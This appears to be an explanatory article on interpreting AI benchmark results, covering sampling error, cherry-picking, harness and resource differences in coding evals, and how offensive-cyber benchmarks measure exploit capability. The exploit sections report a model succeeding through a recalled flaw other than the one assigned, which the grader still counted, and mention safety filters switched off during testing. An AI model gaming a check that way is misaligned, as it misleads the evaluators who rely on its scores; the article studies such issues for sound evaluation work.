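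Wang accepts one defence of small benchmarks, that hard tasks can't be passed by guessing, but only for a first success. If a model solves a famous open problem, nobody objects that the sample size is one. Once several models pass some of the tasks, finding out which passes more takes as large a sample as any other comparison. Wang also criticises the original Terminal-Bench paper for basing its confidence intervals only on variation between runs, which leaves out the role of chance in the choice of its 89 tasks.

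### What a report has to disclose

A reader needs the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each one, and whether the score is an average, a best run or a pass@k. For small samples, the report should give the actual counts. To compare two models properly, a reader also needs both models' pass or fail results for every task and the project each task came from. If a company doesn't want to release those, the correlation between the two models' results is a useful substitute. Miller recommends publishing it along with the score difference and its standard error.

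Anthropic's main table for Mythos Preview contains no standard errors, although Miller wrote these recommendations while working at Anthropic. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 doesn't give error bars or the number of runs. Readers can still calculate a rough standard error for both companies' scores, but they can't compare the models task by task.

Standard errors also leave out differences in hardware, reasoning effort and time limits. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the set-ups are known to match.

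### Picking the best of many results

The formulas also assume that nobody picked the result for its high score. The best of ten runs that differ only by chance is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, reporting only the best run adds about 2.3 points with no real improvement. In the randomness study, DeepSWE-preview's best run was 2.6 points above its average.

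The same thing happens when a developer tries many prompts or harness settings and reports the highest score. If 20 settings are equally good, the top-scoring one will look nearly three points better than it is. Readers can't detect this from a report that gives only that setting's score and an ordinary standard error.

Choosing among benchmarks has a similar effect. If a company compares its new model with an equally good rival on 20 unrelated benchmarks, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant lead for the new model, which the company can then headline. Leaderboards have this problem too, since ranking six models involves 15 pairwise comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore recommends comparing models question by question and correcting for the number of comparisons.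 The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by that number. With 20 comparisons, a gap then has to be about three standard errors wide, instead of two, to count as significant. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified is well over three standard errors.

In R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026), Mythos Preview beat the best competitor listed in 17 of 18 published comparisons, with a median lead of 13.1 points in those 17. If each comparison were a coin toss, it would win 17 or more about once in 14,000 tries. But the benchmarks overlap in what they test, and Anthropic chose which ones to publish. Point Estimate notes, for example, that the system card leaves out the harder FrontierMath tests, while OpenAI doesn't report GPT-5.5's score on the mathematical olympiad that Anthropic used. The count is good evidence that Mythos Preview was a strong model,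 but not that it would win 17 of 18 comparisons if someone else chose the benchmarks.

Developers can avoid most of this by naming the benchmarks and settings before they see any results. If they need to try several settings first, they can do so on one set of tasks and report the chosen setting's score on a different set.

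## Matching the test conditions behind two scores

In Anthropic's April 2026 table, Mythos Preview scores 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GPT-5.4 scores 75.1%, a figure that comes from OpenAI. When Anthropic ran GPT-5.4 itself, in OpenAI's Codex CLI harness and under the benchmark's normal limits, the model scored 68.3%. Mythos Preview's lead is therefore about 7 or 14 points, depending on which GPT-5.4 score one uses. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so chance can explain part of the difference between the two GPT-5.4 scores. The rest may come from the harness, the reasoning effort, or the limits on tokens, time and computing resources.

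### Harness

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, which earlier harness comparisons had rarely done. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed the outcome of 26%.

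Four of the models also ran on 445 easier tasks. On these tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points in eight of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent.

One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when a response hits the length limit. Another was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar exception. Across three harnesses, the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than two points, while Inkling's ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%.

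Harnesses seem to matter more on Terminal-Bench. The maintainers ran several models on version 2.1 both in the developer's own harness and in Terminus 2, a neutral one. These are the results on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard:

| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% |
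| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic models scored about 3 to 5 points higher in their developers' harnesses than in Terminus 2, the shared harness, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 8 points lower. Gemini 3 Pro is level with Opus 4.8 in Terminus 2 and almost 13 points behind when each model uses its developer's harness. Both comparisons are fair, the first for judging the models and the second for judging the products that customers use.

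A poorly suited harness can lower a model's score far more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified in a harness made for such tasks and 34% in a general-purpose one. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports a more recent case from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

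### Reasoning effort

A model can rank above or below a rival depending on its effort setting. Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 page also lists results for OSWorld 2.0, which tests models on 108 long computer tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 44.3% at maximum effort and 36.9% at high effort. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 39.3% at maximum effort, which falls between Opus 5's two scores.

Many tables mix effort levels. In the main results of *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, for example, Kimi K3 ran at "max", Opus 5 at "xhigh" and GPT-6 Astra at "high". The same label may also mean different amounts of thinking at different companies. Epoch AI says that some harnesses set or adjust the effort themselves, in ways an evaluator can't correct or even see.

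More reasoning effort doesn't always raise a model's score. According to the claudefa.st blog post *Claude Opus 5*, the model scored 43.3% on the coding benchmark Frontier-Bench at maximum effort and 44.3% at a lower setting, though the one-point gap may be chance. When Liu and Han turned off thinking for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on their 45 hardest tasks, its score fell by 11 points in the mini-SWE-agent harness but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two.

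Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) shows each model's score at the effort level where it scored highest. That is reasonable if the same rule applies to every model, although a model tested at more levels has more chances at a lucky score.

### Token limits

Evaluators can limit the tokens in a whole attempt, in a single response, or in the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once.

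The first limit matters most when a task benefits from long searching. Anthropic's chart for BrowseComp shows Mythos Preview's accuracy rising as the total budget grows. Extra tokens help less when a model is stuck. In the harness study for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the typical successful run by the same model in the same harness.

The limit on the length of a single response is easy to overlook. Liu and Han reran each of the 73 tasks on which OpenCode had cut off Qwen3.8-27B, twice with the old limit and twice with a higher one. Out of 146 attempts at each limit, 86 succeeded with the old limit and 99 with the higher one. This is consistent with truncation having caused some of the failures, but chance could also produce a gain of this size.

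When the context window fills up, the result depends on how the harness handles it. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a 20,480-token window and compared two versions of one harness on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. One version kept the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 43 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Frontier models often have windows of up to a million tokens, so they fill them much later.

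### Time limits

Mythos Preview scored 82% in Anthropic's first Terminal-Bench run and 92.1% in its second, which had a four-hour time limit and also used repaired tasks. According to Terminal-Bench, the repairs alone later raised Opus 4.6's score in Claude Code by 12.1 points, so they could account for Mythos Preview's whole 10-point gain. Some repairs also loosened resource limits. To isolate the effect of time, Anthropic would also have had to run the repaired tasks under the old time limits.

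GPT-5.4 gained less from the same changes, rising from 68.3% to 75.3%, so Mythos Preview's lead in Anthropic's own tests grew from 13.7 to 16.8 points.

A fixed time limit also lowers the score of a model that runs on slow servers, because the model completes fewer steps before time runs out. Anthropic used the same kind of connection as its customers so that the score would reflect the speed those customers get. It has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but hasn't measured by how much.

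On other benchmarks, time limits have made little difference. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives each model 50 minutes per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of 642 tasks. The code it had written by then passed on 65 of them, so more time could have added at most 13 tasks, or 2 percentage points. Liu and Han reran one set of tasks with a limit of ten hours instead of about an hour and a half. This eliminated all the timeouts but changed the number of successes by only one.

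### Memory and processors

Anthropic's February 2026 study of infrastructure noise began when the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system gave each container (the sealed-off environment a task runs in) exactly that amount and shut it down as soon as it needed more. The official leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the recommended amount briefly.

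Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. These are the main results:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | no significant change (p = 0.40) |
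| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount made the test more reliable without making it easier. Containers crashed less often, but most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so the model must have been solving tasks it couldn't solve before.

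In the task `bn-fit-modify`, for example, the AI model must fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data science packages. This works with generous memory, but under strict limits the container runs out of memory during installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. Strict limits therefore favour models that use little memory, while generous limits favour those that make good use of heavy tools.

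Anthropic ran a smaller check on SWE-bench, with 227 tasks and ten attempts at each. Five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. A small gain is expected because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources. The pattern held for several Claude models, but Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested it on other companies' models.

Anthropic recommends setting both a guaranteed amount of resources for each task and a higher limit at which the container shuts down. For its Mythos Preview tests, Anthropic guaranteed the recommended amount and allowed up to three times as much.

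In the study, Anthropic also advises doubting leaderboard gaps below three points unless the set-ups are known to match. Its scores varied by almost 2 points across moderate resource settings, and it estimates that chance usually adds another 1 to 2 points. But three points is a low threshold for a benchmark as small as Terminal-Bench, because chance alone can produce a larger gap and scores at the most extreme resource settings differed by 6 points.

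### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than usual, then chose limits, such as eight hours of running time, that were low enough to be practical but didn't affect the scores. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and responses that exceed the length limit.

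The new limits still don't suit every model equally. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the response limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. A setting that allows longer responses might have helped, but the maintainers had left it off.

Fable 5's score rose much more than GPT-5.6 Sol's between Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0. GPT-5.6 Sol was just ahead on version 3.0, with 34.4% to Fable 5's 33.8%, but Fable 5 leads on version 4.0 by 44.5% to 37.3%. The removal of eight tasks can't explain the whole change, because the average number of tasks Fable 5 solved also rose, from about 25 to about 29. The extra successes must come from the looser limits, the repairs to other tasks, or chance.

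### Equal tokens or equal cost

A model may score higher only because it used more tokens or more money. Matching two models on tokens can give a different winner from matching them on cost, because prices per token differ widely. For example, the table below compares Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which both ran on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Claude Code at maximum effort. The first three rows use the totals on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, whose scores are consistent with five attempts at each of the 66 tasks. The last two rows assume that each model keeps using tokens and money at its average rate.

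| | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts out of 330 | 191 (57.9%) | 214 (64.8%) |
| Tokens used | 2.7 billion | 8.0 billion |
| Cost | $6,200 | $4,700 |
| Successes with 2.7 billion tokens | 191 | about 72 |
| Successes with $4,700 | about 145 | 214 |

Fable 5.1 is far ahead at equal tokens, but Opus 5.5 is well ahead at equal cost. Opus 5.5 used three times as many tokens, but each cost about a quarter as much on average. These estimates are rough because a model with a lower limit might use tokens more efficiently. An exact comparison would need new runs with the same limit for both models.

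A comparison at equal cost is more useful to someone choosing a model to buy, but it becomes outdated when prices change. It also depends on how vendors charge for repeated input, since a harness resends the conversation so far to the model at every step. Vendors discount this input, and Liu and Han found that one charged 29% of the full price for it and another 3%.

Tokens aren't a fixed unit of work either. Models divide text into tokens differently, and a token takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. The number of tokens a model uses also depends on the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol used about half as many tokens as Fable 5 for a similar score. On a science benchmark from Terminal-Bench, the two models again performed about equally, but Fable 5 used about a quarter fewer tokens.

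The harness can change the cost even when it barely changes the score. GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks it solved. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a more extreme case: Claude Opus 4.5 used 65 times as many input tokens in one harness as in another but scored 5.7 points lower.

### Who ran the test

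GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have both been tested on Terminal-Bench 2.1 several times, and which model scores higher depends on the source. The first two rows come from R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) and the last two from Vals AI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard.

| Source of the scores | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 88.0% | 78.9% |
| Anthropic | about 81% | 82.7% |
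| Terminal-Bench, developers' harnesses | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, Terminus 2 | 78.2% | 74.6% |
| Vals AI, Terminus 2 | 76.4% | 71.9% |
| Vals AI, developers' harnesses | 57.3% | 69.7% |

Each company ranks its own model first and reports a score for it about 4 or 5 points higher than the official leaderboard does. This can happen without dishonesty, because developers know which settings suit their own models and have less reason to find the best settings for a rival's.

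The two evaluators' independent results in Terminus 2 agree quite well. Both scored GPT-5.5 about 4 points ahead, and their scores for each model differ by less than 3 points. Their scores for Fable 5 are almost identical.

Independent tests can go wrong too, and scores from the same named harness can differ greatly. Vals AI's score for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's harness is 26 points below the official one. Vals AI's runs in that harness lasted less than half as long as those in Terminus 2, so the model may have been working at a lower effort setting or stopping early.

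This also affects the apparent tie between GPT-5.5 (82.7%) and Mythos Preview (82.0%) on Terminal-Bench 2.0. OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's score itself, but in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), the model scored 73.2% with Terminus 2, the harness Anthropic used for Mythos Preview. That would put Mythos Preview almost 9 points ahead, although effort and other settings may have differed.

More recent scores reported by developers are closer to the leaderboard's. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI reported 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, and the leaderboard lists 58.2%. Anthropic reported 55.8% for Fable 5.1, about 2 points below the leaderboard's figure. Looser limits may be one reason for the closer match, because small differences in speed or memory now rarely decide whether a model passes a task.

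By November 2026, outside evaluators had tested newer models. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro first at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon second at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra third at 64.1%. One firm ran all three, so many of the differences described above don't apply. But the effort settings still differed, with Gemini at high and GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum, and the gap between first and third place is only about two tasks.

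### What has to match

Before setting two scores side by side, check that these conditions match:

- **Tasks and grading:** the benchmark version, the selection of tasks and the number of attempts. Terminal-Bench 4.1, for example, has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 but updated tests.
- **Harness:** the same one for both models, or each developer's own for both.
- **Effort:** a comparable level, or the best level for each model.
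- **Tokens:** the limits on the whole attempt, a single response and the context window.
- **Time and hardware:** the time limit, the speed of the model's servers, and both the guaranteed and the maximum memory and processing power.
- **Access and refusals:** what the model could reach on the web, and whether refusals count as failures. Counting them that way lowers Fable 5.1 from 85.0% to 79.0% in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).
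- **Evaluator:** the same one for both models. If that isn't possible, look for a third model that both evaluators tested, and see how far apart their scores for it are.

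## Reading scores on single hacking tasks

Hacking scores need all the checks that coding scores do, plus a check of which stages of an attack the benchmark tests. Most benchmarks test only one or two of the several stages, and a model that scores above 80% on one stage can score below 20% on the next.

### Finding, reproducing and exploiting a flaw

Discovering a flaw, such as a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory, is a separate skill from developing an exploit for it. An attacker needs both, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against treating them as one, because a model can improve a lot at one and only a little at the other.

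Reproducing a described flaw, usually by crashing the program, comes in between. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) points out that this proves someone can reach the flaw, but not that an attacker could do any harm with it.

The skill a task tests depends largely on what the model is told. According to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, the hardest set-ups supply only the code, as if nobody knew about the flaw yet, and easier ones add a description of the flaw or the fix. *CyberGym* has four such levels. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the benchmark's flaws at the main level, which includes a description, and 3.5% with the code alone. Published CyberGym scores are normally for the main level, so they provide little evidence of how well a model can discover unknown flaws.

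The main benchmarks divide up like this:

- **Discovery:** SEC-bench Pro, with 183 flaws in two browsers' JavaScript engines.
- **Reproduction:** CyberGym.
- **Exploitation:** ExploitBench and ExploitGym.
- **Discovery and exploitation together:** Cybench, the AI Security Institute's capture-the-flag suite, and FrontierCyber.

Other benchmarks also cover repair. BountyBench has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching flaws, according to the Stanford AI Lab. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) follows 920 flaws from discovery to repair.

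### What each benchmark asks for

| Benchmark | What the model gets | Standard defences | What counts as success | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | a competition puzzle | depend on the puzzle | retrieving the flag | average success in one attempt |
| AI Security Institute suite | a puzzle at one of four levels | depend on the puzzle | retrieving the flag | average of five runs |
| CyberGym | code and a description | not tested | a crash that the repair prevents | one |
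| ExploitGym | code, a description and a triggering input | off in the main results | retrieving a secret string through the given flaw | one, of two hours |
| ExploitBench | code, a description and the repair | on | up to 16 graded capabilities | three runs, pooled |

Capture-the-flag puzzles come from competitions or from evaluators, who plant the flaws. Wang and colleagues note that the programs in these puzzles are usually small. Cybench has 40 puzzles, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points. Its leaderboard shows the share a model solves "unguided", meaning without help on intermediate steps.

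The AI Security Institute allows up to 2.5 million tokens per run on its two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute's report on the model omits the number of expert tasks, so readers can't calculate a standard error.

CyberGym runs programs with sanitizers, which are checks that stop a program as soon as it misuses memory. Sanitizers make crashes easy to detect but also prevent exploitation, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the programs without them for ExploitGym. A model could therefore score 100% on CyberGym without being able to exploit anything.

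In ExploitGym, the model has to break into a running copy of the program and retrieve a secret string. An AI judge then checks that it used the flaw it was given. Mythos Preview met both requirements on 157 of the 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. The models retrieved the string on 226 and 210 tasks respectively, often through a different flaw that was easier to exploit. Counting every successful break-in would have narrowed the gap between them from 37 tasks to 16.

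Two details may have slightly favoured Mythos Preview. Wang and colleagues report that it had an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues say all the models had identical prompts. Claude was also the only judge of its runs, while most other models' runs had two judges. When Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human experts, Claude wrongly approved 2 of 28 exploits that used another flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes.

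*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers. The model sees the repair for each flaw, which shows where the flaw is, but has to work out how to trigger it. Automatic checks record how far the model gets, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own choice. Each run lasts up to 300 turns, and a capability counts if the model shows it in any of three runs.

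Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws, or 44%. No other model did so in the standard harness, although GPT-5.5 did it once in Codex CLI. Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of its three runs on each of those 18 flaws, so its single-run success rate across all 41 was probably closer to 30%. Cheng and colleagues also count three runs in which the harness coached the model, which raises the total to 21 flaws, or 51%.

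### Why the percentages can't be compared

These are Mythos Preview's results on four of the benchmarks:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| CyberGym | 83.1% |
| AI Security Institute, expert level | 73% |
| ExploitBench, running its own code | 44% |
| ExploitGym, defences off | 17.5% |
| ExploitGym, defences on | 5.0% |

CyberGym's score is highest mainly because the model only has to crash the program. For the last row, the tasks that the model had solved with the defences off were rerun with them on. The model succeeded again on 45 of 157 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on 21 of 120.

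Mythos Preview did better on ExploitBench, even with defences on, than on ExploitGym with them off. The choice of software doesn't fully explain the difference, because 185 of ExploitGym's tasks also involve V8. With defences on, the model exploited 17 of those, or 9%, compared with 44% on ExploitBench.

One reason is that ExploitBench's flaws are known or strongly suspected to let an attacker run code, while ExploitGym also includes flaws that may be harmless. ExploitBench also pools three runs and supplies the repair, which ExploitGym withholds. ExploitGym gives no credit for using the wrong flaw, but it makes the start of the task easier by supplying an input that triggers the right one. Nobody has measured how much each difference affects scores, so a score on one benchmark can't be converted into a score on the other.

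The limits on each run differ too. Lee and Brumley chose a limit on turns because a time limit penalises models that run on slow servers. They note that under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, some models took about eight times as many turns as others. With six hours per task, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits, while Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes.

Even two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. GPT-5.5's 120 successes on ExploitGym amount to a score of 13.4%, but Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives the same model 25.95%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a later version of the benchmark with 869 tasks, no internet access and no time limit, so its scores come from a different test than those of Wang and colleagues.

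Safeguards can reduce a model's score to zero. Wang and colleagues switched off the companies' filters for their main results. When they switched OpenAI's filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it could use any tools.

Some benchmarks use units other than percentages. SCONE-bench tests attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain. Its score is the total simulated money a model steals, so a single valuable contract can make a large difference. On 12 recent cases, with eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of this lead to Mythos Preview being the only model to exploit every contract.

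### Working out the ceilings

Epoch AI estimates that the highest fair score on CyberGym is about 95%, because roughly 5% of its descriptions are too vague to show which flaw the model should trigger. This is close to the result of the benchmark's own quality check, in which people reviewed 300 descriptions and found 96% informative enough.

The highest achievable score on ExploitGym is much lower, because some of its flaws can crash a program but can't be used to run code. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI privately that they thought 60% to 70% of the flaws were exploitable with the defences off. This is an expert estimate rather than an audit, since some tasks have no known working exploit.

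Dividing a score by the ceiling gives the success rate on the tasks that are possible. If the ceiling is 65%, about 584 of the 898 tasks are possible, and Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 26.9% of those.

| ExploitGym result | Published score | If 70% are possible | If 65% are possible | If 60% are possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 17.5% | 25.0% | 26.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | 19.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% |
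| GPT-6 Astra (later version) | 42.4% | 60.6% | 65.2% | 70.7% |

Rescaling doesn't change which model is ahead, but it shows how much room is left. Astra failed more than half of the tasks, yet it may already exploit about two thirds of the flaws that can be exploited. The benchmark could be saturated at a published score of 65%.

The ceiling also affects how to read a failure. Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws, while the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it judged the flaw unexploitable. That conclusion would be right in perhaps a third of the tasks, but it earns no credit on the benchmark.

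A faulty grader can also lower the highest score a model can get. OpenAI found that SEC-bench Pro's public grader didn't always correctly identify which part of the code had caused a crash, so it rejected some correct answers. OpenAI added an AI agent to investigate the cause, so OpenAI's scores of 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol are not comparable with scores from the original grader.

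### Why CyberGym couldn't separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5

Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, a gap small enough that chance alone could explain it. Testing both models on more flaws of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty, but it wouldn't settle which model is better at hacking.

Dividing the scores by the 95% ceiling gives 87.5% and 86.1%, which seems to leave some room for improvement. Epoch AI suspects there is much less, because the instructions don't make it clear that only crashes from the described flaw count. It cites results from Anthropic in which frontier models succeed more than 95% of the time if any crash counts. If that is true of Mythos Preview, at least 12 of the 17 percentage points it lost came from tasks where it crashed the program by triggering the wrong flaw. A small lead could then mean that a model interpreted the instructions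 better, rather than that it was better at finding ways to crash programs.

Later models' scores also suggest that CyberGym is close to saturation. Machine Heart lists 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for authorised security work.

Most importantly, CyberGym doesn't test exploitation, where the two models differed most. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 66 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed, while the reverse happened on 29. That 37-task lead is 3.8 standard errors by the task-by-task formula, and would still be about 3.4 after removing five possible judging mistakes. However, GPT-5.5 was ahead on flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with 22 successes to 12.

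### How GPT-6 Astra used up ExploitBench

When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered every public exploit benchmark too easy for the model. ExploitBench appeared in May as one of two harder ones. By September it was saturated as well. These are the scores in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100.0% | 78.5% |
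| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 39.0% | 5.5% |

Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so the original benchmark can't measure any improvement from more effort or a better model.

The second row is for an internal benchmark of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company built it because of "contamination concerns". The system card gives an example from ExploitBench, in which Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled another publicly known V8 flaw and used that to run its code. ExploitBench's final step checks only whether the code ran, so it counts exploits like this as successes.

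Astra's scores of 100% and 39.0% measure different things, so the 61-point gap between them doesn't show how much of its score came from memory. For the 100%, OpenAI pooled five attempts at each flaw and gave full marks if any of them managed to run code. The 39.0% is probably an average over repeated attempts. It can't be the share of flaws that Astra exploited at least once, because with 20 flaws that share would be a multiple of 5%.

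If so, pooling five attempts could have raised the score a lot. If Astra always succeeded on some flaws and never on others, the pooled score would still be 39%. If it had a 39% chance on every flaw, the pooled score would be 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. Under the same rules, the drop could therefore be from about 8 to 61 points, and partial credit for incomplete exploits could make it even smaller.

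The new tasks are also harder in some ways. They involve official releases of Chrome as well as V8 on its own, and the model has to use the flaw it is given. OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may not allow an attacker to run code. If only 65% of them allow it, as Epoch AI assumes for ExploitGym, Astra's 39.0% is 60% of the highest possible score. With only 20 flaws, the standard error could be as large as 11 points.

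The 300-turn limit lowered at least one model's score. OpenAI calls Sol's 5.5% an artifact of that limit and reports that Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

Memory probably raised Astra's score on the original benchmark, but the published results can't show by how much. A better test would score the old and new flaws the same way and include a model trained before either set became public. If that model also did much worse on the new flaws, those flaws would have to be harder.

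Another option is to split a single benchmark by date, as *CyberGym* did in 2025 with four models. It compared each model's scores on flaws that became public before and after the model's training data ended. None of the differences was statistically significant, though the newer groups had only 88 to 142 flaws. CyberGym's newest flaws are from April 2025, so this check doesn't work for models trained on later data.

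However, memory probably doesn't explain Astra's lead over Sol. Sol is the older model, so neither is likely to have seen the new flaws in training. Astra still exploited them more than three times as often, even using Sol's higher score. On the original benchmark, Astra's score was only 1.3 times Sol's, because scores couldn't go above 100%.

Astra also did much better than Sol on two tests built from unpublished material. In SRE-Bench, a model must work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. The test uses 262 files made from privately written programs. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and Sol solved 55.9%. OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges, almost all involving previously unknown flaws. Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on one.

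### Testing models on current software

Benchmarks built from known flaws go out of date as those flaws enter training data. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* instead gives models current software and hardware and a fixed goal, such as gaining access that an ordinary user shouldn't have. Irregular, a security company, doesn't plant any flaws or choose a route in advance. A model may have to discover a new flaw, or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

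| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Even if they solved none of the same challenges, Astra's lead would be 4.7 standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. However, several challenges may involve the same product, which would make the result less certain.

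The difficulty levels are less reliable. Irregular estimates them before each run, because nobody knows in advance what a solution will require. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. So a high score on Hard challenges doesn't necessarily mean that a model can solve all the Easy and Medium ones. There are only seven Elite challenges, and a model that fails all seven could still have a true success rate of up to 41%, by the Clopper-Pearson interval.

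FrontierCyber scores are comparable only if the models were tested on the same versions of the same products, as Astra and Sol were. Irregular reports the new flaws it finds to the products' developers, and once they release fixes, the test is different for the next model.

Tests on "current software" may also run with some of its defences turned off. In one challenge, Astra used a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. With normal settings, an attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

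## Reading results on simulated networks

An attacker who can exploit one program is far from controlling a company's network. The AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that even expert capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out such a sequence without help, from a given starting point to a goal such as reaching a protected database.

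AISI's early hacking tests were adapted from public competition puzzles. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defenders who monitor a network.

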